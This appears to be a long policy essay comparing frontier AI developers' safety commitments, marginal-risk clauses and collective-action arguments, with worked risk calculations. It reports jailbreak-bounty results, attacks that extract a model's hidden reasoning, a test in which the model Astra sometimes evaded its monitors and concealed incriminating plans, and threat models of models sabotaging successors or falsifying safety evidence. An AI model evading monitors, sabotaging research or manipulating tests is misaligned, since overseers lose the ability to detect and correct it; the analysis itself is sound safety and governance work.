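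A simple calculation shows how the conditions interact for a closed model, which meets the first condition. Suppose its safeguards stop a given attacker with probability *h*, he obtains a copy of the model with probability *l*, and he finds an equally useful unguarded model with probability *u*. If these events are independent, the probability that he gets no help is *h*(1 − *l*)(1 − *u*). With safeguards that work 95% of the time, a 2% chance of a leak and no unguarded alternative, this is about 93%. A 50% chance of finding an alternative lowers it to about 47%, and raising the safeguards' success rate from 95% to 99% then increases it only to about 49%.

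The structure is real, though the numbers are invented. A company controls the first condition completely, has considerable influence over the second and third, and has almost none over the fourth. Most of the danger can therefore remain even if the company's safeguards are excellent and its Safeguards Report is accurate. The safeguards still have some value then, because they deny help to people who don't know about the alternative or can't run it.

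### How well the safeguards have held

The second condition has the most published evidence. Anthropic's researchers tested an early version of their classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues. They gave 183 people ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get the model to answer all ten. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a prompt that works on one question because somebody working on a weapon needs answers to many questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found one.

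That version needed too much computing power and refused too many innocent requests, so Anthropic built a lighter one that was practical to use. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary users by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then opened a public contest to break the lighter system, with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

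In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Anthropic presented a successor that cut the added computing to about 1%. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguard would withstand an attacker with more time or an automated system that can search day and night.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But finding them had become much harder. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Safeguards this strong would stop most casual users but not a skilled team with a day to work on them, at least until the company noticed the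 jailbreak and blocked it.

By OpenAI's figures, Astra refuses 91.5% of jailbreak requests, so classifiers or monitoring have to catch the other 8.5%. If the classifiers missed one in twenty of those, independently of the refusals, about 0.4% of attempts would succeed, and a person who made a thousand attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. High refusal rates alone therefore do little against someone who is free to keep trying. Monitoring and account bans matter because they limit the number of attempts. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier models and ran new automated attacks, but it gives no overall rate for the combined protections.

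There is less evidence on the third condition, and it is less reassuring. OpenAI tested whether attackers could extract the hidden reasoning a model generates before it answers, which is especially useful for training a copy. The average attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards. OpenAI had judged the original safeguards sufficient for release in September. That judgment was not necessarily wrong, because extracting some reasoning falls far short of building a dangerous copy, and few people could match the strong automated attacks used in the test. But the results show that a company can judge its safeguards adequate when one type of attack still often gets past them.

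OpenAI also released Astra knowing that its monitoring for loss of control had a weakness. In tests where OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its reasoning. OpenAI weighed this against results showing that Astra broke safety restrictions less often. That judgment may have been right, but no published rule specified how much the lower rate of violations should offset the weakness in monitoring.

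### The company as judge of its own case

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose products it supports. They decide which attacks to test, when to stop testing and what to publish. They also stand to lose sales and spend more on computing if they find their safeguards inadequate. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his allegation that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet tested that claim, but a company that judges its own safeguards has a conflict of interest regardless of its culture.

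Internal judgment has some advantages. A company's engineers know its systems best, and a full public account of the weak points would help attackers. Internal review can also stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development. But outsiders can't tell how often internal review should have stopped a release and didn't. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the advisory group's recommendations, and employees can request a summary. The public gets the company's reasons, which OpenAI may redact.

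Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to seek outside review. OpenAI commits to outside tests of safeguards only if it thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available, and its advisory group "may opt" for independent opinions. Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Anthropic's written commitments go further. The GovAI researcher says it has committed to seeking external review, under certain conditions, of its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. Anthropic also pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, so at least some of the evidence comes from people who profit when the safeguards fail.

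OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when it announced that four organizations would place assessors inside the company. According to ITPro, the organizations can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

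*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, says critics found the assessors' access well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask it to approve more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

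The assignments also cover a limited range of subjects. As ITPro describes them, all four concern how models behave and how well OpenAI can monitor them, which bears mainly on loss of control. None tests whether a malicious customer could get past Astra's refusals and classifiers. Outsiders can still test for misuse by attacking the product, as the UK institute does, and report what they find. But OpenAI doesn't need their agreement to release a model, and unless a law requires an audit, neither do its rivals.

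## What one company promises and what it asks of the whole industry

Even if a company judges its own safeguards perfectly, they protect the public only from its own models. Anthropic rebuilt its safety policy around this problem in February 2026. Version 3.0 added separate recommendations for the whole industry and dropped an earlier promise to pause if the company's protections fell short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this structure.

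In most of its recommendations, Anthropic asks developers for "a strong argument" that a certain kind of catastrophe has not become much more likely, rather than a fixed list of controls. It chose this form because it can't yet say which tests or protections future models will need. It concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, so it would rather have third parties judge.

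### The four thresholds

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer | What Anthropic expects of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or improve them | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe | To meet the recommendation, without a guarantee |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND Level 4 | Not stated |
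| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Show that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | To meet the recommendation, without a guarantee |
| Automated research | Carry out security research, logging, alignment tests and jailbreak searches, and publish the findings | Show that states, malicious insiders and the models themselves are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe | To lead the industry in reducing risk, without guaranteeing safety |

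For known weapons, Anthropic's plan for itself is nearly the same as its recommendation for the industry. The recommendation includes protection against jailbreaks and precautions against opportunistic theft of the model weights, such as central control over software updates. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already cover both. The company found that it could introduce them alone "at reasonable costs", and its only reservation is that attackers keep adapting.

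For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a much stronger attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs that lacks only one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design the weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such a model well enough that even this team would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, which it never claimed would stop a state that targeted the company. It says it expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons, but doesn't say this for new ones.

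The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it asks of the industry narrows again for misaligned systems. In the near term, this threshold mainly concerns models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with their successors' training or with evidence about their own safety. In its written plan, Anthropic promises only disclosure, but it expects to be able to make the argument it recommends to others. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts such an argument in a series of numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic cautions that future models may get better at recognizing tests and manipulating the results.

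The gap is widest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold show three things:

- No user, even one backed by a leading state, has become much more likely to cause a catastrophe with the product or with stolen weights.
- Malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to and including the chief executive, can't use the models to do so either.
- The models themselves have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By this stage AI systems may have done much of the safety research, so the developer must consider that they may have falsified the evidence.

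Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is mostly a list of projects. The company will pursue "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical development activity, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. It had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. But a company can complete all of these projects and still be unable to show that its models are safe, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee this alone.

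The plan therefore falls further short of the recommendation in the last row than in the first, but the gap does not widen at every step. It is small where the threat is a novice or the company's own model, and large where the threat includes a well-funded team or a state.

The last row matters now because Anthropic declared its threshold met in November. Zinner noted that at the time of the stock-market filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by mid-July, just short of a doubling, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations doubted that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development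 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders need such a report to judge how far the company is from its own recommendation.

### Five developers and one catastrophe

Anthropic defends the two lists with a collective-action argument. It says the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one company can spend heavily on safety and reduce that danger very little.

If five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer cuts its chance to 0.1%, the total falls to 1 − (0.999 × 0.99⁴), or 4.0%. If all five do so, it falls to 0.5%. One company can therefore remove nine-tenths of the risk it creates while more than four-fifths of the total risk remains.

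Suppose instead that all the danger comes from attackers who use whichever model is least protected. When one company improves its safeguards, the attackers switch to another company's model. The total stays at 4.9% until the last company acts.

| Developers that cut their risk | Total if the risks are independent | Total if attackers move to the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
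| 2 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the risks are independent, each company's effort lowers the total by about 0.9 percentage points whatever the others do, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify doing less. But if attackers move between companies, a company that acts alone achieves nothing directly, and almost all of the possible reduction in risk depends on coordination.

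Loss of control is mostly a risk that a company can manage alone. When a company improves its monitoring, a model that is sabotaging research there doesn't move to a rival. This may help explain why Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation on misaligned systems without waiting for anyone else.

Misuse is closer to the second case, but only when attackers can find another model that is about as capable. If only one company has a model that can replace a rare weapons specialist, its safeguards have their full effect until a competitor catches up, because attackers have no other model to use.

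Theft of model weights fits the second case well. A state that wants a powerful model can steal it from whichever leading developer has the worst security. Google DeepMind made this argument when it updated its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, warning that one developer's security measures lose much of their social value unless the rest of the field adopts them too. The argument is convincing when several developers have comparable models. It is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief who wants the best model can get it only from that company.

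Coordination could also reduce the security each developer needs. Anthropic's recommendation would base the required level of security on the strongest likely thief who is not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If the regime included the governments with the best hackers, every company in it could presumably meet the recommendation with weaker defenses.

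Automated research doesn't fit neatly into either category. A company that delays using a new model gives itself time to find faults in it, which is useful whatever its rivals do. But the delay also affects which company is ahead, and so who will be responsible for the most powerful systems.

### Could stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic has warned that a careful developer might make the world less safe by pausing alone, which is a stronger claim than saying one company's caution achieves little. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded in June that pausing alone would be easier to arrange than a joint pause, but argued that it would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going.

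This claim depends on how rivals respond when the careful developer leaves. If that developer, already down to 0.1%, stops work entirely while its four rivals each keep a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls only from 4.04% to 3.94%. If its departure made the rivals slightly more reckless, raising each one's chance to 1.03%, the total risk would be higher than before it left.

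If the developer that stops is instead as dangerous as the rest, the total risk falls from 4.90% to 3.94%, and each rival's risk would have to rise to about 1.25% to cancel the gain. The case for staying in the race therefore depends heavily on the company being much safer than its competitors. That case is hardest to make at the automated-research threshold, where Anthropic says it can't guarantee how safe its models will be.

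The argument also assumes that a careful company affects its rivals' behavior mainly by losing ground to them. Anthropic's leaders, however, have long believed that they can influence competitors by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. His second essay describes one way this works: he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

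Acting first is worth far more than the table suggests if it persuades other companies to follow. If all four others did, the total would fall to 0.5% under either assumption. There is some evidence of such influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and some companies introduced classifiers for biological weapons. But the claim that Anthropic's policy encouraged these steps comes from Anthropic itself, and the same companies also faced pressure from governments and researchers. A company that leads by example may also prompt others to weaken their safeguards if it weakens its own.

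### Whether OpenAI draws the same line

OpenAI has not published a comparable table, and its April 2025 safety framework does not pair a company plan with a stricter recommendation for each risk. The framework's High and Critical thresholds describe what OpenAI requires of itself.

In a report published in early June 2026, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of innovation "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should determine the rules and safeguards. The common standards it proposed in November follow the same approach.

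OpenAI has not moved any of its safeguards into a separate list for the industry, so its own written promises remain intact. Its framework also gives readers less to check than Anthropic's table, which shows where Anthropic expects to fall short of what it considers adequate. Readers would have to work out from other documents which protections OpenAI thinks are insufficient unless everyone adopts them.

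### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives reasons for it that differ somewhat from the official one. He thinks the old policy had become a poor tool for making a company safer. He does not see the race to powerful AI mainly as a coordination problem, and he does not think these policies were ever mainly meant to solve one.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. Strong protection against jailbreaks required many teams to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and a public promise made that easier. But people generally understood the policy's next level to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the thresholds for it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing,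 perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would amount to a pause. Staff could try long-shot projects or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

Such a promise can also distort a company's assessment of its own models. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would stop development, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, reports that the serious consequences of declaring a threshold crossed had given Anthropic an incentive not to do so. A company that can admit to a danger without stopping work may be more honest about it but may also do less to address it.

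Karnofsky's other main reason is that the evidence about a risk can be ambiguous. Nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, and after a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, but couldn't show that the risk was low. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and thinks it weakens the public case for action by governments and other developers. Karnofsky expects other risks to stay in this zone for a long time. He argues that a company that paused alone during that period would probably appear to be raising a false alarm. He does not rule out a future pause to raise the alarm, but thinks Anthropic should decide that when it can see the evidence and the political situation.

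This is a strong argument against a promise to pause automatically. Nobody in 2023 could have known how unclear the tests would be. The argument is a much weaker reason to make few firm promises of any kind, because a company can commit to staffing levels or internal controls without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. They became more favorable as they studied it, and they accept that the collective-action problem is real. They also point out that Anthropic reduced its promises about future protections without weakening any already in place. One of those future protections, RAND Level 4 security, now appears only among the recommendations.

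In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use an exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because a promise the company would not keep gives the public false confidence. The new policy also requires Anthropic to explain in its Risk Reports why it continues to develop and deploy models, including some it uses only internally. According to their analysis, no other frontier developer does this in a structured way.

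They mostly criticize Anthropic for leaving out promises it could still have made alone. They suggest setting minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability. Either would cost little and would not depend on competitors. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

One of the changes in Anthropic's policy is especially hard to explain by a need for coordination, because a company can write a safety argument about its own models without help from its rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy removes that threshold. Anthropic still recommends a strong argument to the industry, but only at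 the higher threshold for automated research. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before the new policy took effect and has continued to publish such analysis, so it seems to have given up the obligation more than the practice.

### A real limit or a cost the company could bear

The claim that a measure "needs coordination" can mean that it would not work unless rivals adopted it, that no company could carry it out alone, or that a company acting alone would lose too much business or too much of its lead. The first two are real limits. The third depends on how much loss the company can bear, and critics have good reason to examine it closely. The measures Anthropic recommends, or has declined to promise, differ widely in which of these reasons applies.

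| Measure | Would it help if one company did it? | Main obstacle | Need for coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against leading states | Less if rivals' comparable weights are easier to steal | Years of work, perhaps with government help | Strong |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next | Yes, for faults in that company's models | Lost ground to rivals | Partial |
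| Controls on employees, including the chief executive | Yes | Slower research | Weak |
| Minimum safety staffing or board approval | Yes | Modest cost and less flexibility | Very weak |

Security against states is the most plausible example of a real limit on what a company can do alone, but Anthropic illustrated it misleadingly. The company cited RAND's judgment that Level 5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies, yet Anthropic's own recommendations call for security roughly in line with Level 4. Karnofsky's argument about the shortage of time is more relevant, but it concerns how much delay a company can accept and doesn't show that Level 4 is unachievable.

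Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It can easily afford more security engineers. But going public may make delays harder to accept. Legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could cloud decisions such as whether to hold back a risky model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests against its social mission, but that requirement doesn't specify how much profit it should give up.

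Recent events show that the company can bear some delay. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This let it move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Amodei had also written in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical post on a personal blog, quotes this admission and argues that outsiders can't confirm the newer delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had meant to begin. The post also notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but acknowledges that this is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

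The sharpest dispute is over Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days when it recommends 60 to 90. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost absurdly small. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the capabilities that worry him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the recommended length would total 360 to 540.

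Anthropic could reply that a longer wait would be much more damaging to a company that adopted it alone. A rival that used each new model immediately would gain time in every generation, and those gains might compound. This is a reasonable argument for some difference between the two numbers, but it doesn't show that 14 days is the longest wait the company could sustain alone. Anthropic has published no estimate of how much of its lead it would lose by waiting 30 or 60 days. Some of its forecasts for future models are also confidential, so outsiders can't easily make the estimate themselves.

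Critics also dispute how much harm falling behind would do. Anthropic warns in its policy that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that a company can set a good example from second place, and adds that the safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are badly inadequate. Amodei partly concedes the first point, writing that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Slipping a few months behind is very different from dropping out, because a company in second place could still study advanced models and recruit good researchers.

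Of the measures on the industry-wide list, controls on insiders are the clearest example of something a company could do alone. If an employee can misuse an unrestricted internal model, better controls at that company reduce the danger whether or not its rivals follow. Anthropic plans extensive logging, which addresses part of the problem, but it has not promised to show that even its chief executive couldn't get around the rules. Such controls would slow some research, but the company could choose to accept that.

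Williams and Freund propose also judging the claim by how hard Anthropic works for the coordination it says it needs. Early in 2026 they found that it was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for. In June the company backed a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped "under the same conditions", as Fortune (2026) reported. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. Amodei's November proposals are more specific, and they would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. Until a government adopts them, though, recommending them requires very little of Anthropic, so the 14-day wait and the postponed training run are better evidence of what the company will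 give up by itself.

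## What happens to the promises when rivals do less

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written rules for how their promises change depending on what other developers do. The rules are based on **marginal risk**, the risk one model adds to the risk already present from other models and tools. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from one unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds less risk than the first did.

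The earlier formula for containing misuse illustrates this reasoning. Suppose a company lets its safeguards weaken, so that they stop 80% of attackers instead of 95%, while the chance of a leak stays at 2%. If attackers have no alternative, about 15 more in every hundred get help. If nine in ten can find an equally useful unguarded model, the weakening helps only about 1.5 more in every hundred, because most of those 15 would have got help anyway.

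This calculation treats other companies' conduct as fixed. Anthropic states this assumption when it defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The companies that build those systems could avoid the risks, even though Anthropic can't.

### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

OpenAI's rule is in section 4.3 of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

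- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's shorter version of the rule, which says that after such a release "we may adjust our requirements". The full conditions are narrower than this wording suggests. OpenAI could not weaken its protections against biological misuse in response to a rival's carelessness about cyberattacks, and it could not use the rule in secret.

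These conditions still leave OpenAI a lot of room to reduce its safeguards. If a rival's model has no effective safeguards, almost anything OpenAI does will be more protective, so the main limit left is the judgment about overall risk. OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in that risk, and section 4.3 doesn't require it to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

It may also be hard to confirm that a rival is careless. In its post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Outsiders can attack a rival's product, but they can't see the rival's monitoring or internal controls. An open-weight model is easier to judge because anyone can download and test it, so releasing one seems most likely to trigger the rule.

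OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly, because its Safety Advisory Group already considers other companies' models when it judges safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight this gets. The group could conclude that a modest safeguard is enough because other companies' models already make the danger high, and OpenAI might then never need to use section 4.3 or give the public notice it requires. This reading may be uncharitable, since OpenAI wrote a separate rule for lowering its requirements and promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but an outsider would find it difficult to rule out.

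### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its protections fell short. Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

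By late 2024, Anthropic's policy resembled the one OpenAI adopted the following April. Both made strong protections the default but allowed the company to weaken them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed that default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if its competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which will probably be the usual case because developers know little about one another's safeguards. The old rule kept Anthropic's strong promise in place unless it could show that a rival was careless, while the new rule applies the weaker promise unless Anthropic can show that its rivals are careful.

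Williams and Freund mainly object that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking the pledge would have damaged the company's reputation, and that keeping it would have sent a credible signal that might have moved others to act. They doubt that Anthropic would have the same effect by publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably high and then defending a release. They also say that people who had believed the pledge was binding lost trust, and that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

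Anthropic replies with its collective-action argument against stopping alone, but it has also tried to make clear that it might still stop. Williams and Freund wrote in March that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the promises it now makes unconditionally. In April, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it may consider a pause in situations its competitor rules don't cover, and the current wording is "strongly consider." This offers some reassurance about Anthropic's intentions but doesn't replace the pledge, because a company can seriously consider a pause and decide against it.

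### Three competitor scenarios

Anthropic has three commitments in place of a general pledge, and each depends on what its competitors do. Two of them can delay development or deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | Anthropic's commitment | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
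| Rivals have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that kind of argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A rival has a better mitigation | The measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

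The commitment for a company in the lead is the most demanding, but it is limited by the size of that lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed a year to make its model safe, its promise would require a wait of less than three months. After that, it could continue even if it had not finished the safety work.

Anthropic's commitment to match well-protected rivals depends on strong evidence of safeguards at *all* the relevant developers, so a single careless competitor can cancel it. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance of all four doing so would be about 41%. The commitment does give competitors a reason to document their safeguards, since doing so helps create an obligation for Anthropic. Anthropic hopes commitments of this kind will help prevent a race to the bottom.

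Williams and Freund welcome the promise to match a better mitigation and encourage other companies to copy it. It is the easiest of the three to apply because one good example from one competitor is enough. It is also the only one that covers less capable models, including those that could help someone make a known biological weapon but could not automate research. But Anthropic promises only to try, and a competitor's measure doesn't count if it would cost Anthropic more to adopt.

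Anthropic has not committed to delay in the situation that motivated the new policy, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, it can go ahead on the basis of marginal risk, with some extra duties.

### When marginal risk carries the decision

The duties begin if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. Its Risk Report must then cover four more subjects:

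1. How its current and future models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows.
2. How that comparison affected its assessment of the risk.
3. Any benefits of keeping its models in use or developing more capable ones.
4. What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough, but if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. OpenAI has no equivalent requirement in section 4.3, so the chief executive would presumably decide as usual.

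Anthropic's procedure is the stronger safeguard because two other bodies would have to accept the argument before the company could rely on it. But Anthropic doesn't define when marginal risk has played a "major role", and its own staff write the analysis. Williams and Freund saw a similar danger in the old policy's exception, which would have given the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. An executive who wanted to avoid a difficult board meeting would also have an incentive to say that marginal risk had played only a minor role.

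Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total risk. Readers can then see the size of the danger as well as the company's share of it.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind warns that one developer's security is worth much less if others don't match it. A marginal-risk clause rests on the same premise, but the warning alone is much less specific than OpenAI's rule. It gives no way to judge whether a rival is careless and sets no minimum for Google's own protection.

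Meta's framework of February 2025 took existing tools into account at an earlier stage, by including only outcomes that were "net new". Such a test can work like a marginal-risk clause if a company keeps adding its rivals' latest models to the comparison. A competitor's careless release could then take a risk off the list without the company ever having to announce that it had lowered a safeguard. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline guards against this.

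### Ten small additions

The obvious objection to marginal-risk clauses is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the background risk of a catastrophe is 3%, and ten firms release models one after another, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each firm judges its own contribution small compared with the risk that existed before its release, but together they raise the risk to 5%.

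| Firm | Risk before its release | Risk after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Fifth | 3.8% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Tenth | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

None of the firms has lied, but together they have raised the risk by two-thirds. The test also gets easier to pass as the total risk rises, because each firm measures its own contribution against a total that includes everyone else's.

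A fixed baseline would not solve this, because each firm would still find an increase of only 6.7% over the original 3%, and all ten would go ahead. A ceiling on the total would work, since a limit of 3.5%, for example, would allow only two firms to release their models. But somebody would have to set the limit and decide which two firms could go ahead, and no firm can do that for the others.

OpenAI's rule offers some protection against this ratchet. Suppose one careless firm's safeguards stop 40% of attackers and nine other firms' stop 95%. If all nine adopted OpenAI's rule, they could in principle weaken their safeguards to just above 40% but no further, so the least careful firm would set the floor. Each firm that weakened its safeguards would also give attackers another alternative, which would make the next firm's weakening look less harmful.

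Whether OpenAI would let this happen depends on how it reads the condition about overall risk. It might approve every step if it counted only the direct effect of its own change, but it would probably have to refuse early on if it also counted the firms likely to follow its example. The second reading fits better with its stated aim of avoiding a race to the bottom, but section 4.3 doesn't require it.

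Anthropic's rules deal with the first firm better than with the tenth. A company with a clear lead at the automated-research threshold can't use its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead and must show that it has contained the risk. The tenth firm could go ahead if its board and trust agreed. It would have to disclose that the total risk was high and its own share small, but disclosure doesn't stop the total from rising.

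Defenders of the clauses reply that a firm that holds back alone lets careless firms take the lead. The example partly supports this. If the tenth firm stays out, the risk is 4.8% instead of 5.0%. But if its customers and researchers move to the other nine, and each becomes riskier by just over 0.02 percentage points, the benefit disappears. A late entrant that adds little risk could easily do more harm than good by stopping.

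The reply is much weaker for the first firm. Nobody else has released a model yet, so if it holds back, the other nine can't use a rival's release as an excuse for their own. If its restraint persuaded them to wait too, the risk would stay at 3%. But they might release anyway, and the first firm would then have given up its lead for very little.

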